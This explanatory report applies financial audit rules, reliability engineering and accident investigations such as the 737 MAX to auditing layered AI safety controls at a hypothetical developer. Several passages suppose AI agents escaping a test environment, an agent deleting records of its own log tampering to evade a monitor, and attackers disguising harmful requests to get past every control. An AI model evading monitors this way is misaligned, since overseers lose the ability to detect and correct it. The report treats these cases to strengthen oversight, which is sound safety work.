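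Suppose Larkfield bills its customers with a program that multiplies their usage by prices from a table. A second employee is supposed to review every change to the table before it takes effect. The program also logs each change, and a manager is supposed to read the log every Friday and correct any mistakes. An error of $5 million would be material to Larkfield's accounts. Eight weeks before the end of the year, someone enters a wrong price that adds $2 million a week to recorded revenue.

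| Review of changes | Log of changes | What happens to the wrong price | Largest error in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | Read every Friday | The reviewer stops it | None |
| Skipped | Read every Friday | The manager finds it within a week | $2 million |
| Done | Unread | The reviewer stops it | None |
| Skipped | Unread | Nobody finds it before the year ends | $16 million |

Either weakness alone is tolerable because the other control keeps the error well below $5 million, but the two weaknesses together allow an error more than three times that amount. The PCAOB therefore tells auditors to consider whether controls are interdependent or redundant, and how deficiencies interact. If several deficiencies affect the same account, the auditor should determine whether they add up to a material weakness. Larkfield would have a material weakness even if every price in the table were correct,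 because severity depends on the errors the controls could let through.

Splitting the work can also hide a problem in this example. Suppose one auditor examines only the review of changes and another examines only the log. The first finds that nobody reviews the changes but considers this minor because there is a log. The second finds that nobody reads the log but considers this minor because there is a review. Each auditor has excused a weakness by relying on a control that doesn't work, and neither notices because they didn't examine the control they relied on.

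### Compensating controls

A compensating control limits the harm done by a weakness in another control. For example, if nobody reviews the price changes, the manager's reading of the log every Friday can limit the harm. Auditors have to consider compensating controls when judging a weakness, which often helps the company. But a compensating control counts only if it works precisely enough to prevent or detect a material error. If the manager read the log only every four weeks, the error could reach $8 million before anyone noticed, and the reading would no longer compensate for the missing review.

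The auditor also needs evidence that the compensating control works. An earlier version of the American standard, published in the SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004), directed auditors to evaluate whether compensating controls were effective. The current text is less explicit, but its general rules imply the same requirement. An auditor must test a selected control directly and can't infer that it works just because no errors have turned up. Asking staff is not enough on its own. If the manager says they read the log every Friday, the auditor should look for signs that they did, such as notes or corrections.

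This rule causes trouble for a narrow audit. Suppose Larkfield's classifier misses 12 per cent of forbidden requests, and management replies that the refusal training will stop most of those. Management may be right, but Larkfield left the refusal training out of the audit, so the auditor has no evidence that it works and can't count it as making up for the classifier's misses. Larkfield would have to add the refusal training to the scope or accept a finding on the classifier alone.

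The PCAOB doesn't require an auditor of internal control to search for deficiencies less severe than a material weakness, and it bars the auditor from reporting that none were found, even if that is true. The SEC text of 2004 had a similar ban, on the grounds that readers might misinterpret the limited assurance behind such a statement.

### Restrictions imposed by management

Suppose the auditor asks to see the log of price changes and Larkfield refuses. In an audit of internal control, the auditor must then disclaim an opinion or withdraw, and cannot issue a qualified opinion instead. The same applies if managers refuse to sign the written statements the auditor needs from them, such as a statement that they have disclosed every deficiency they know about. If the auditor has already found a material weakness and plans to disclaim an opinion, the PCAOB still requires the report to describe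 that weakness, so managers cannot hide it by blocking the rest of the audit.

The international rules for financial statements are more gradual. Under IAASA's edition, an auditor who learns of a serious restriction after accepting the job first asks management to remove it. If management refuses, the auditor normally informs those who oversee the company, such as its board, and looks for other ways to get the evidence. If the auditor can't get it, they qualify the opinion when the possible effects are contained. When the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor withdraws if that is legal and practical, and otherwise disclaims an opinion.

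A narrow scope agreed at the outset is different, as in the earlier example of an audit of the balance sheet alone. Similarly, under the American rules on internal control, the auditor may leave out a business and still give a clean opinion if SEC rules let management leave it out of its own assessment. But the auditor must disclose the omission and judge whether management was entitled to it.

The other example is PCAOB's *AS 6115*, which allows an opinion on whether a single material weakness, reported in an earlier audit, still exists. A company that has fixed the weakness can use the opinion to tell investors before the next annual audit. The opinion does not cover the company's internal control as a whole, but the auditor must know a lot about it. They must have audited all of the company's internal control in the latest annual assessment, or have taken on the current year's audit and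 learned enough to do this work. They must also evaluate every control needed to meet the control objective, including older ones that worked before. A weakness with pervasive effects, such as a poor attitude to control throughout the company, is probably unsuitable for this kind of opinion.

Stating that an audit's scope is narrow doesn't always make the scope acceptable. Companies sometimes label a note to their accounts "unaudited", which is much like an exclusion statement. The PCAOB accepts the label if the note isn't needed for a fair presentation. But if the auditor needs to examine the information to form an opinion on the accounts as a whole and can't, the auditor must qualify or disclaim the opinion despite the label. A company that presents its financial position and results but omits its cash flow statement will also normally get a qualified opinion, because it has claimed to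 present more than it did. A company that asks for an audit of its balance sheet alone hasn't made that claim.

Larkfield's auditor could apply the same reasoning to each exclusion. Suppose the contract excludes "IT administration", including the records of who changed the classifier's settings. Without those records, the auditor can't conclude that the classifier operated effectively from July to December. The exclusion then restricts the audit of the classifier, even though both sides agreed to it in advance. But the auditor could probably leave out the isolated test environment and still give an opinion on how the classifier handled public traffic. Readers would need information about that environment to judge whether Larkfield is safe, but the auditor has not offered an opinion on that.

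### Which rules carry over to safety controls

Financial statements are a defined whole, and a listed company's auditor has to report on them. Larkfield hasn't asked for an opinion on its safety as a whole, so its auditor has no such opinion to refuse, and the ban on piecemeal opinions doesn't apply. The concern behind the ban remains, because readers can miss an exclusion statement more easily than a disclaimer. It would be greater if the auditor had learned, while testing the monitor, that agents had escaped from the test environment. A clean opinion with a bland exclusion statement would then come close to what the standards forbid.

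Accounts also have settled criteria. The 2004 standard in the SEC notice required managers to assess their controls against a recognised framework that a body of experts had established after wide public consultation, and the framework had to pass tests much like those the international standard sets for criteria. AI safety has no framework with the same standing. A financial auditor can go through the accounts and check that a tested control covers each important claim. An AI auditor would first need a list of possible harms, and two competent auditors might draw up different lists. The AI auditor can still work in the same top-down order, starting with the harms and then choosing the controls, whereas Larkfield started with two controls.

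Third, accounts are all measured in money, so it was easy to compare $16 million with $5 million in the billing example. An auditor has no common unit for adding a missed request for help with a weapon to an agent's theft of passwords. Some accounting errors also have a rough limit, since a company generally can't overstate a balance by more than the amount it recorded. A safety control may have no such limit, and one missed request could do more harm than a thousand others.

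Even so, the rule about combinations carries over well because it doesn't depend on exact numbers. Auditors can judge whether a deficiency creates a reasonable possibility of error without calculating a percentage, and the PCAOB treats materiality as depending on qualitative factors as well as size. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield turns off the classifier's blocking of chemistry questions for a test and forgets to turn it back on. A colleague who reviewed the change might have asked when the test would end, and someone who read the log might have noticed the next morning. If nobody reviews the change or reads the log, the blocking could stay off for months. An auditor can see that these two weaknesses are serious together without assigning them a dollar amount.

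The rule about compensating controls also applies to safety, but it should probably be stricter there. Larkfield can refund a week of wrong bills, but it can't take back instructions for making a weapon. Reading the log the next morning would be soon enough to correct a pricing error but might be too late to prevent harm from a dangerous chemistry answer. The SEC text similarly distinguishes overlapping preventive controls, which may counter the limits of a single control, from controls that detect errors afterwards, which may do so only partially.

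Restrictions by management damage evidence about safety just as much, but the rule against them would be less effective. A listed company must have its financial statements audited, so its managers can't avoid a disclaimer by asking for a smaller audit. In a voluntary audit like Larkfield's, a developer that expects trouble with a control can leave it out of the contract, and the auditor will never have to ask for the records.

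The financial rules leave a larger gap. The rule about combinations starts from deficiencies, so it helps when two or more controls are weak, but it offers little help with an interaction failure, in which parts that each meet their specification cause harm by the way they work together. The nearest rule is a short paragraph in the international standard on modified opinions. It requires auditors to disclaim an opinion when they have enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but cannot form an opinion on the whole, because the uncertainties might interact and their effects might accumulate.

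A company might face a large lawsuit and also need to renew a bank loan. The auditor may have good evidence about both but not know whether losing the lawsuit would lead the bank to refuse the loan, or what state the company would be in if it did. IAASA describes the circumstances that call for such a disclaimer as "extremely rare", but they may be much more common among safety controls. An auditor could have good evidence about all four of Larkfield's controls and still not know how they would behave together when a new model does something nobody planned for.

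## When does evidence about each control add up to evidence about the whole?

An auditor can measure how often each of Larkfield's controls misses a harmful attempt and still not know how often they all miss the same one. That rate depends on how the misses overlap and on what each control needs from the others. Engineers have worked on both problems for decades, mostly for nuclear plants and aircraft.

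### Three controls that each miss 10 per cent

Suppose a customer tells one of Larkfield's agents to break into a hospital's network. The model may refuse, the classifier may block the request, or the monitor may halt the agent once it starts looking for a way in. The attack goes ahead only if all three controls miss it. An auditor tests each control on a separate batch of 1,000 harmful attempts and finds that each misses 10 per cent.

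The simplest assumption is that the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one control does not change the chance of a miss by another. The probabilities then multiply, so all three controls miss the same attempt with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. This result is attractive for Larkfield because the controls seem very good in combination, even though each is mediocre.

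But the auditor's tests give no evidence that the controls fail independently. The results would be the same if all three controls missed exactly the same attempts, in which case 10 per cent of attempts would succeed and the second and third controls would add nothing. They would also be the same if no attempt could get past all three. From these tests alone, the auditor can say only that the joint miss rate is between 0 and 10 per cent.

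The ends of this range are the Fréchet bounds. The upper bound holds because every attempt that gets past all three controls also gets past the first, so P(all three miss) ≤ P(the first misses) = 10 per cent. The same is true of the other two controls, so the joint miss rate can't be higher than the miss rate of the best control. The lower bound comes from adding up what the controls stop. Each stops 90 per cent of attempts, so together they could stop everything, and the lower bound is zero. If each stopped only 30 per cent, together they could stop at most 90 per cent, and at least 10 per cent of attempts would get through.

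Testing the controls in pairs narrows the range of possible rates at which all three miss an attempt, but it doesn't determine the rate. If the auditor finds that 1 per cent of attempts get past both controls in each pair, as independence would predict, anywhere from 0 to 1 per cent could still get past all three. The top of that range is ten times the 0.1 per cent that independence would predict.

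The missing information is a conditional probability. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Rausand and Lundteigen calculate the probability that two items have both failed by multiplying the probability that one has failed by the probability that the other has failed given that the first has. Dependence is positive if the first failure makes the second more likely. The auditor measured the classifier's miss rate on harmful requests in general, but as a second layer the classifier matters only for requests that the model failed to refuse. If the classifier misses half of those, the two controls together miss 5 per cent of harmful requests, rather than the 1 per cent they would miss if their failures were independent.

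Dependence can also be negative, meaning that the two controls do better together than independence predicts. This might happen if Larkfield trained the classifier on requests that the model fails to refuse. An auditor could check for this by sending the same requests to both controls and comparing the lists of misses. Larkfield's auditor can't, because the refusal training is outside the audit's scope.

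The arithmetic is different for controls that guard separate routes to harm. The isolated test environment guards against damage by new models that customers never use, rather than adding a fourth layer against the hospital attack. Suppose the layered controls have a 1 per cent chance of letting through a serious harm this year, and the test environment also has a 1 per cent chance. The chance of at least one serious harm is then between 1 and 2 per cent, however the two depend on each other. If nobody has examined the test environment, the chance could be anywhere from 1 to 100 per cent. If the unexamined control were instead one of the layers against the hospital attack, the other layers would still set an upper limit on the chance of that attack succeeding.

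### The beta-factor model

When several controls fail from one shared cause, engineers call it common-cause failure. Reliability engineers seldom know exactly how failures overlap, so they often estimate the overlap with a single number. K. N. Fleming introduced this approach, the beta-factor model, in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen call it perhaps the most commonly used model of common-cause failure across industries.

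The engineer splits each part's failure rate λ into (1 − β)λ, from causes that affect only that part, and βλ, from causes that disable all the parts at once. Beta is therefore the fraction of a part's failures that have a shared cause, known as common-cause failures.

Engineers designed the model for hardware, but it can also be used for misses. Suppose a fifth of each control's misses have one shared cause. Each control's 10 per cent miss rate then divides into 2 per cent that all three controls miss together and 8 per cent that each misses for its own reasons. The joint miss rate is about 0.02 + 0.08³ = 0.0205, almost all of it from the shared cause. This is about twenty times the rate if all misses were independent.

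| Share of misses with a shared cause (β) | All three controls miss | All four miss, if Larkfield adds a similar control |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 0.59% | 0.51% |
| 10% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 20% | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| 30% | 3.03% | 3.00% |

Adding a fourth control cuts the joint miss rate by 90% if the misses are independent, but hardly changes it if 20% of them have a shared cause. Larkfield would do better to find and remove the shared cause.

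The same thing happens with hardware, such as two identical sensors that can each shut down a plant. Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability that both have failed when needed as roughly [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2, where τ is the time between tests. If λτ is 0.02 and β is 0.1, the first term is about 0.0001 and the second is 0.001, so shared causes account for nine-tenths of the risk. With three sensors, of which two must work, the first term triples but the second stays the same, because the engineer has assumed that a shared cause disables every sensor. In practice it may disable only two of the three, and engineers have more elaborate models for such cases.

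Rausand and Lundteigen split a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, the common feature that exposes all the parts to the root cause. Coupling factors include shared design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. In one of their examples, solids plug the single pipe opening that serves two pressure sensors. At Larkfield, one team might write a list of forbidden subjects and use it to train both the model and the classifier. If the team forgets a subject, the omission is the root cause and the shared list is the coupling factor.

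### Where the values of beta come from

Engineers estimate beta from expert judgement, checklists or records of past failures. Humphreys's 1987 checklist has eight items, such as separation, similarity, training and procedures. An expert grades each item from worst to best, adds up the scores and divides by 50,000. The resulting beta ranges from about 0.001 if every grade is the best to about 0.30 if every grade is the worst. The international standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of 37 questions, which gives a beta between 0.01 and 0.1 for sensors and between 0.005 and 0.05 for the logic units that process their signals.

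These checklists give rough estimates. Rausand and Lundteigen report that critics of the IEC list say that many questions are ambiguous even to designers, that nobody has explained the scores, and that a plant can make one or two of the suggested improvements without changing its beta. Nuclear engineers have better data, including an international exchange of failure records that began in 1994. AI developers have no comparable records, so a beta of a fifth for Larkfield is only an illustration.

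Even without a reliable value, an auditor can follow a practice of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. When NRC inspectors find a defect in one component, analysts raise that component's estimated chance of failure. They also adjust the chance that all the redundant components in its group will fail together, since the defect might have affected the others too. The NRC says this second adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the defect's importance. It also cautions, in another report, that modelling uncertainties can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure. Still, if Larkfield's auditor finds that the classifier misses requests in Welsh, it would be sensible to ask whether the refusal training misses them too.

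In *Scientific Certification*, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, writes that engineers can calculate the failure probability of several hydraulic systems on an aircraft only if they assume no common-mode failures, which he equates with "no overlooked design flaws". That assumption may be reasonable for pipes that wear out at different times. But a classifier doesn't wear out, and nearly everything that can go wrong with it is a matter of design, training or settings.

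### Attackers who choose their attempts

Engineers can estimate beta for pumps from past failures because dust and poor maintenance don't change in response to the defences. But an attacker can look for whatever the controls have in common.

Suppose nine-tenths of harmful requests are blunt and one-tenth are skilfully disguised. Each of the three controls misses 2 per cent of the blunt requests and 82 per cent of the disguised ones, so each misses 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10 per cent overall. Suppose also that, among requests of the same kind, the misses are independent. All three controls then miss 0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.82³ of the requests, or 5.5 per cent. This is 55 times the 0.1 per cent expected if misses were independent across all requests, because the disguised requests are hard for every control, even without a broken part or a shared list.

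If the attackers learn that the disguise works and send only disguised requests, each control misses 82 per cent of them and 55 per cent get past all three, although Larkfield has changed nothing. The 10 per cent ceiling from the Fréchet bounds no longer applies, because it held only for the mix of requests that the auditor tested. Even if two weaknesses are unrelated, an attacker may exploit both in a single message by combining a trick that works against the model with one that works against the classifier.

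Attackers can also try again. If each try has a separate 2 per cent chance of getting past all three controls, someone who tries 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the controls failed independently, the chance would be 0.1 per cent per try and 5 per cent over 50 tries. An attacker who succeeds can also reuse the method or publish it. A fixed beta is therefore doubtful for misuse by customers, though it may be more useful for accidental faults, such as a server failure that disables the classifier and the monitor together.

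### Assumptions and guarantees

The controls so far have worked in sequence, each able to work without the others. But Larkfield's monitor relies on a log of what each agent does, so it can't check any action the log leaves out. Computer scientists handle this kind of dependence with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which they prove that each part will meet a stated guarantee if certain assumptions hold. The guarantee for the whole follows only if another part, or something outside the system, makes each assumption true.

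*Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models*, a 2016 presentation by the American avionics company Rockwell Collins, includes a toy example with three components that process numbers.

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A | Input below 20 | Output below twice the input |
| B | Input below 20 | Output below the input plus 15 |
| C | None | Output equal to the sum of its two inputs |
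| Whole system | Input below 10 | Output below 50 |

Whether the system meets its guarantee depends on how its parts are connected. Suppose A and B both receive the system's input, and C adds their outputs. The input is below 10, so A's output is below 20, B's is below 25, and the total is below 45. Every assumption holds and the system meets its guarantee.

Now suppose B receives A's output instead. A's output is below 20, so B's assumption still holds, but B's output can now be anything up to 35. With an input of 9.9, A could produce 19.7 and B could produce 34.6, for a total of 54.3. The system then fails to meet its guarantee even though A, B and C all meet theirs. An auditor who tested A, B and C but did not check how they were connected would give both systems the same report.

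The SOC 2 opinion on ANS has much the same form, with working controls at Azure as one of its assumptions.

Even when every assumption matches a guarantee, the argument can fail if it is circular. Suppose Larkfield keeps the log on a computer that its agents can access. One auditor shows that the monitor will halt any agent that tampers with the log, if the log is complete. Another shows that the log will be complete, if the monitor halts any agent that tampers with it. Each assumption matches the other auditor's guarantee, but together the two findings don't show that either control works.

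But suppose an agent deletes the record of its own tampering before the monitor reads it. The log is now incomplete, and the monitor doesn't halt the agent. Both auditors' findings are still true, because each auditor said only that one control would work if the other did, and both of those statements can be true when neither control works.

Rushby (2001) warns in *Modular Certification* that such reasoning is "circular and potentially unsound" and has to be done with care. One way to repair the argument is to put the steps in order. Suppose the system records each action before carrying it out, and waits for the monitor to check the record. The log is complete at the start. If it is complete up to action 57 and the agent tries to delete a log entry as action 58, the monitor checks the record first and halts the agent, so the log remains complete. The same reasoning applies to every later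 action. A simpler repair is to move the log to a computer that the agents can't change, so its completeness no longer depends on the monitor.

### What a part does when it fails

A safety assessor must show that the parts work together and that nothing goes badly wrong when some of them fail. Rushby wrote his report when authorities certified aeroplanes as a whole and manufacturers wanted to certify some software once and reuse it. This was difficult because engineers define the connections between parts for normal operation, and a failure can create new ones.

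His example is Concorde. The tyres normally affect the rest of the aircraft mechanically, through the wheels, and by giving off heat when the crew retracts them after take-off. Engineers can test tyres for strength and durability with those connections in mind. But a disintegrating tyre can also pierce the fuel tanks in the wing. The same tyre might pose no such danger on a different aircraft, so nobody could discover the hazard by examining the tyre alone.

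Rushby concluded that separate certification was infeasible in its most general form. He thought it could work for software functions that share a computer on board, under some further conditions:

- Something outside the functions must keep a faulty one from corrupting another's data or blocking its communications. Engineers call this partitioning.
- Each function needs guarantees for abnormal operation as well as normal operation, so that the others can prepare for its failure.
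- A fault in one function must not cause a worse fault in another, which could then set off a worse one in the first.

The second condition would be hard for Larkfield to meet. Its auditor would need to know what the monitor does when the log stops arriving, and a specification written only for normal operation won't cover this. The monitor might halt every agent, or it might find no suspicious actions in an empty log and let them all continue.

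In the strictest case, a part behaves safely whatever the other parts do. Rushby notes that this includes things that look actively malicious. This would be a good standard for a monitor of AI agents, since the monitor exists for the occasions when an agent does something it shouldn't. An auditor who could show that the monitor contains an agent whatever the agent does would need little evidence about the agent's training. But if the auditor has to assume that the agent never tampers with the log, they are assuming part of what the monitor is meant to ensure.

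### Fair parts in an unfair system

Some properties carry over easily from parts to wholes. If no part of a car contains lead, the car contains no lead. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that fairness does not always carry over from automated classifiers to the systems built from them. They call a classifier fair if people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of a favourable result.

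Their main example is online advertising, which I illustrate here with invented numbers. Ana and Ben are equally qualified for a job. An employer has an 80 per cent chance of bidding to show each of them its advertisement, which is fair. A seller of household goods has a 70 per cent chance of bidding for Ana and a 20 per cent chance of bidding for Ben, which is also fair for selling household goods because Ana is much more likely to buy. There is room for only one advertisement, and the seller pays more, so it wins whenever both bid.

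Ana sees the job advertisement only when the seller doesn't bid and the employer does, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 per cent. For Ben, the probability is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. The two are equally qualified but have very different chances of seeing the advertisement, even though an auditor would find nothing wrong with the employer's classifier.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks, apart from trivial cases, and any rule for choosing between competing advertisements, there are classifiers that are fair alone but unfair in combination. The theorem doesn't show how often real systems have this problem, but they cite field studies that found similar effects in advertising.

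The platform can fix the problem without changing either classifier by picking one of the two advertisers at random and running only that advertiser's classifier. If it chooses by coin toss, Ana and Ben each see the job advertisement with a probability of 40 per cent. However, the platform then shows fewer advertisements. Ana would see one of the two with a probability of 75 per cent, down from 94 per cent.

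Dwork and Ilvento also show that seemingly unfair parts can form a fair system. They conclude that testing components without understanding the whole system isn't enough to show whether the system is fair. The employer's auditor could double the number of tests and still miss the problem, because the problem comes from the seller's bids and the rule for choosing a winner. Safety is a different property from fairness, but an auditor of safety controls faces a similar difficulty.

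### Accidents in which every part works

Safety engineers have studied accidents with the same structure. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2016) distinguishes component failure accidents, in which one or more parts fail, from component interaction accidents, in which the parts may all do what their specifications require. This report calls the second kind an interaction failure.

*Engineering a Safer World* uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft, to show that a system can fail even when none of its parts does. When the landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The software's engineers had been told that such signals would indicate a landing, so the software shut down the engines when it received them. Neither the legs nor the software had failed. The spacecraft crashed because its designers had not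 accounted for the effect of the legs on the software.

Two auditors could have examined the legs and the software against their specifications and given clean opinions on both. Miss rates wouldn't have helped, because neither part missed anything it was meant to catch. Leveson adds that design errors like this are not random, unlike the failures reliability engineers usually count. The engines would shut down every time the same signals reached the same software in the same conditions.

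A control can also meet its own safety requirement by making another impossible to meet. Leveson's example is automatic train doors, which must stay closed unless the train has stopped at a platform, but must open anywhere in an emergency. An auditor whose criteria include only the first requirement could pass a door that traps passengers in a fire.

The same pattern appears in organisations. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Leveson describes how different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable without knowing how those decisions would affect one another. The harbour ramp couldn't reach the upper car deck at high tide, so the crew filled tanks to lower the bow. The first officer left the car deck early to keep to the schedule. The captain couldn't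 see the doors and had no indicator light. This is a less pure case than the lander, because the man who should have closed the doors was asleep. But a sister ship had once made the same crossing safely with its doors open, so the open doors alone don't explain the disaster.

Interactions also mean that an extra control can make things worse, contrary to an assumption behind the arithmetic of layers. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where engineers had installed a piece of zirconium as an additional safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. A fourth control at Larkfield might overload the log that the monitor reads, even though adding a control can only lower the calculated joint miss rate or leave it unchanged.

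Leveson argues that interaction accidents are becoming more common because engineers can no longer anticipate or thoroughly test every interaction in a complex design. She concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and her method of hazard analysis starts from dangerous states of the whole system. A classifier may meet its specification and still be part of an unsafe system, and its auditor can't rule this out by testing it more often. It is still a serious problem if a classifier misses most forbidden requests.

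### When evidence about some controls is enough

An opinion on some controls can still support a claim about the whole. The easiest case is a control that would be sufficient by itself. Suppose Larkfield's classifier misses at most 0.5 per cent of requests for help with a biological weapon, and that this is low enough for Larkfield's claim. The joint miss rate can't be higher than that of the best control, so at most 0.5 per cent of these requests get past all the controls, even if the refusal training is useless. The auditor doesn't need to know how the misses overlap.

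This argument holds only if the auditor's test requests resemble what attackers will send, every request passes through the classifier, and no other part of the system can weaken the classifier. Suppose Larkfield saves money by sending the classifier only the requests that the main model marks as doubtful. The classifier's miss rate on its test set would stay at 0.5 per cent, but a harmful request that the main model failed to mark would never reach it. The classifier would no longer be sufficient by itself, because the claim would also depend on the main model's screening, which the audit did not cover.

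A partial opinion can also support a wider claim if the dependencies are few, known and tested. Dulac and colleagues describe air traffic control as deliberately designed this way. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors that don't interact, and limited and controlled the handover of aircraft between sectors. They also kept enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake before it became dangerous. Someone who examined one sector and its handovers could therefore learn a good deal about its safety without examining every other sector.

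Larkfield could design its controls similarly. The monitor might depend on only three things: a complete log, a restriction on who can switch the monitor off, and an engineer who responds to alarms. If the auditor examined all three along with the monitor, the opinion could support a claim about containing agents on the public product. Leaving the refusal training out of scope would matter little, as long as the monitor worked whether or not the model refused.

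The hardest part is knowing that there is no fourth dependency. A list of dependencies from management is weak evidence, since Concorde's engineers could have listed every normal connection between the tyres and the aircraft without mentioning the fuel tanks. Partitioning gives stronger evidence. According to Rushby's *Compositional Certification*, it keeps components from interfering with each other or with the partitioning itself, so they keep their properties when they run together. If the monitor runs on separate computers that agents can't reach, the auditor can rule out a whole class of interference without listing every example.

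The auditor then has to test the dependencies that remain, including what happens when they fail. For example, the auditor could cut off the log while an agent is running and see whether the monitor halts the agent. Larkfield would need to repeat that test whenever it moved the log or gave its agents a new tool, because either change could create a new dependency.

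## Where have approved parts made an unsafe whole?

Official investigators have examined an aircraft, a social network and a tower block where harm followed even though someone had assessed or certified the parts. Narrow scope was never the only cause. We can separate the causes by asking whether competent assessors who had been told the truth would still have missed the danger within the same scope. If so, the scope was too narrow, and if not, the cause was concealment or poor work.

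### A new function and an old sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX is an updated version of an airliner that American regulators first certified in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing countered this partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed a high angle of attack while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

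Two of these aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. On each flight, one of the two angle-of-attack sensors gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down, as Boeing had designed it to do in response to such a reading. On the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. Because a sensor had failed, the crashes were not pure examples of what Leveson calls component interaction accidents, but the failure was dangerous mainly because Boeing had connected the sensor to MCAS.

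The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had certified the aircraft in March 2017. After the crashes, it asked a panel of specialists, including members from nine foreign aviation authorities, to review that decision. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), reported its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

Boeing had applied to certify the aircraft as a change to an existing model. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must show only that the changed areas of a design, and the areas affected by the change, meet the applicable standards. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous model and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the review, even though the danger came from their effect on MCAS. Members of the JATR panel recommended extending certification to "areas affecting a change".

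### An assessment in pieces

Boeing assessed MCAS, but JATR found that the documents Boeing sent to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Boeing had spread the safety analysis over several documents and reused parts of the analysis for the previous model without checking them sufficiently.

Boeing also analysed combinations of failures across the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it considered only the case it thought was worst, in which one sensor stops working while the other gives a false reading. It had already rated that case as catastrophic, so it saw no need to update the analysis when it added MCAS. But a false reading from one sensor could now activate MCAS, and a single failure is usually much more likely than two at once. Boeing kept this analysis as an internal document, although European regulators had recommended making it part of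 the certification evidence.

Boeing then changed MCAS during certification. It had analysed a version that worked only at high speeds, but during flight tests it extended the software to low speeds. JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after that change. Boeing had decided that the analysis did not need revising because it considered high speed the critical case. It had also concluded that repeated false activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the pilots would restore the aircraft's balance after each.

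### Alerts that the simulator tests left out

Boeing's case for MCAS relied heavily on how pilots would respond. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how Boeing tested this. In a flight simulator, Boeing made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have moved it and assessed how pilots responded. Boeing did not simulate a failed sensor because it wanted to study their response to this movement whatever its cause.

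A failed sensor also sets off other warnings, which the simulator tests therefore omitted.

| What the pilots noticed | Simulator tests | Flights with a failed sensor |
|---|---|---|
| The nose dropping and the control column becoming heavier | Yes | Yes |
| A vibrating control column, which warns that the aircraft may stall | No | Yes |
| An alert that the airspeed readings disagree | No | Yes |
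| An alert that the altitude readings disagree | No | Yes |

Pilots on the accident flights had several alerts at once, rather than the single problem that pilots in the simulator had to diagnose, and had to work out which procedure to follow first. The right one was the runaway stabiliser procedure, in which the pilots switch off the stabiliser's electric motor and adjust the stabiliser by hand. The NTSB found that the combination of alerts did not prompt the crews to do this immediately when MCAS first pushed the nose down.

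The omission also influenced the design. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond in time. The rating determined how strict the safety requirements were for the systems that supported MCAS. According to JATR, MCAS had no features to limit the effects of a failure, such as a comparison between sensors. After extending MCAS to low speeds, Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator, but they left the rating unchanged.

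On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same false reading, switched off the electric motor and landed safely. But even that crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The captain switched the motor back on once, and the problem returned almost immediately. The NTSB concluded that the pilots' responses differed on all three flights and never matched the assumptions behind Boeing's rating.

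### Which of Boeing's problems came from scope?

The FAA and Boeing have a serious defence. JATR found that both followed the existing rules in treating the MAX as a changed aircraft, and that FAA staff had no doubt it qualified. According to NTSB, Boeing also based its assumptions about pilots on FAA guidance. So far, this is evidence that the scope was too narrow. Competent and honest people could have stayed within it and still missed how a failed sensor, MCAS and competing alerts would interact.

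The defence doesn't cover everything. JATR noted that the Changed Product Rule was meant to be applied from the top down, starting with the assumption that a change affects the whole aircraft. Boeing worked from the bottom up, presenting each change separately. Some of its engineers described an emphasis on meeting individual requirements without necessarily understanding the safety reasons for them. For MCAS, Boeing also didn't follow its own design instructions, which called for removing a hazard, or adding protective features and warnings, before relying on pilots.

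The regulator had problems too. The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf, and JATR found signs of undue pressure on them. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of its engineers had little experience.

Concealment also contributed. A draft of the pilots' manual contained information about MCAS, but it was removed during certification, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of the function. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the panel found Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators. A wider scope would probably have caught the central problem, because anyone who traced the effects of a false sensor reading through the whole aircraft would have found both MCAS and the alerts.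 The wider scope would not in itself have made Boeing more open or given the FAA more engineers.

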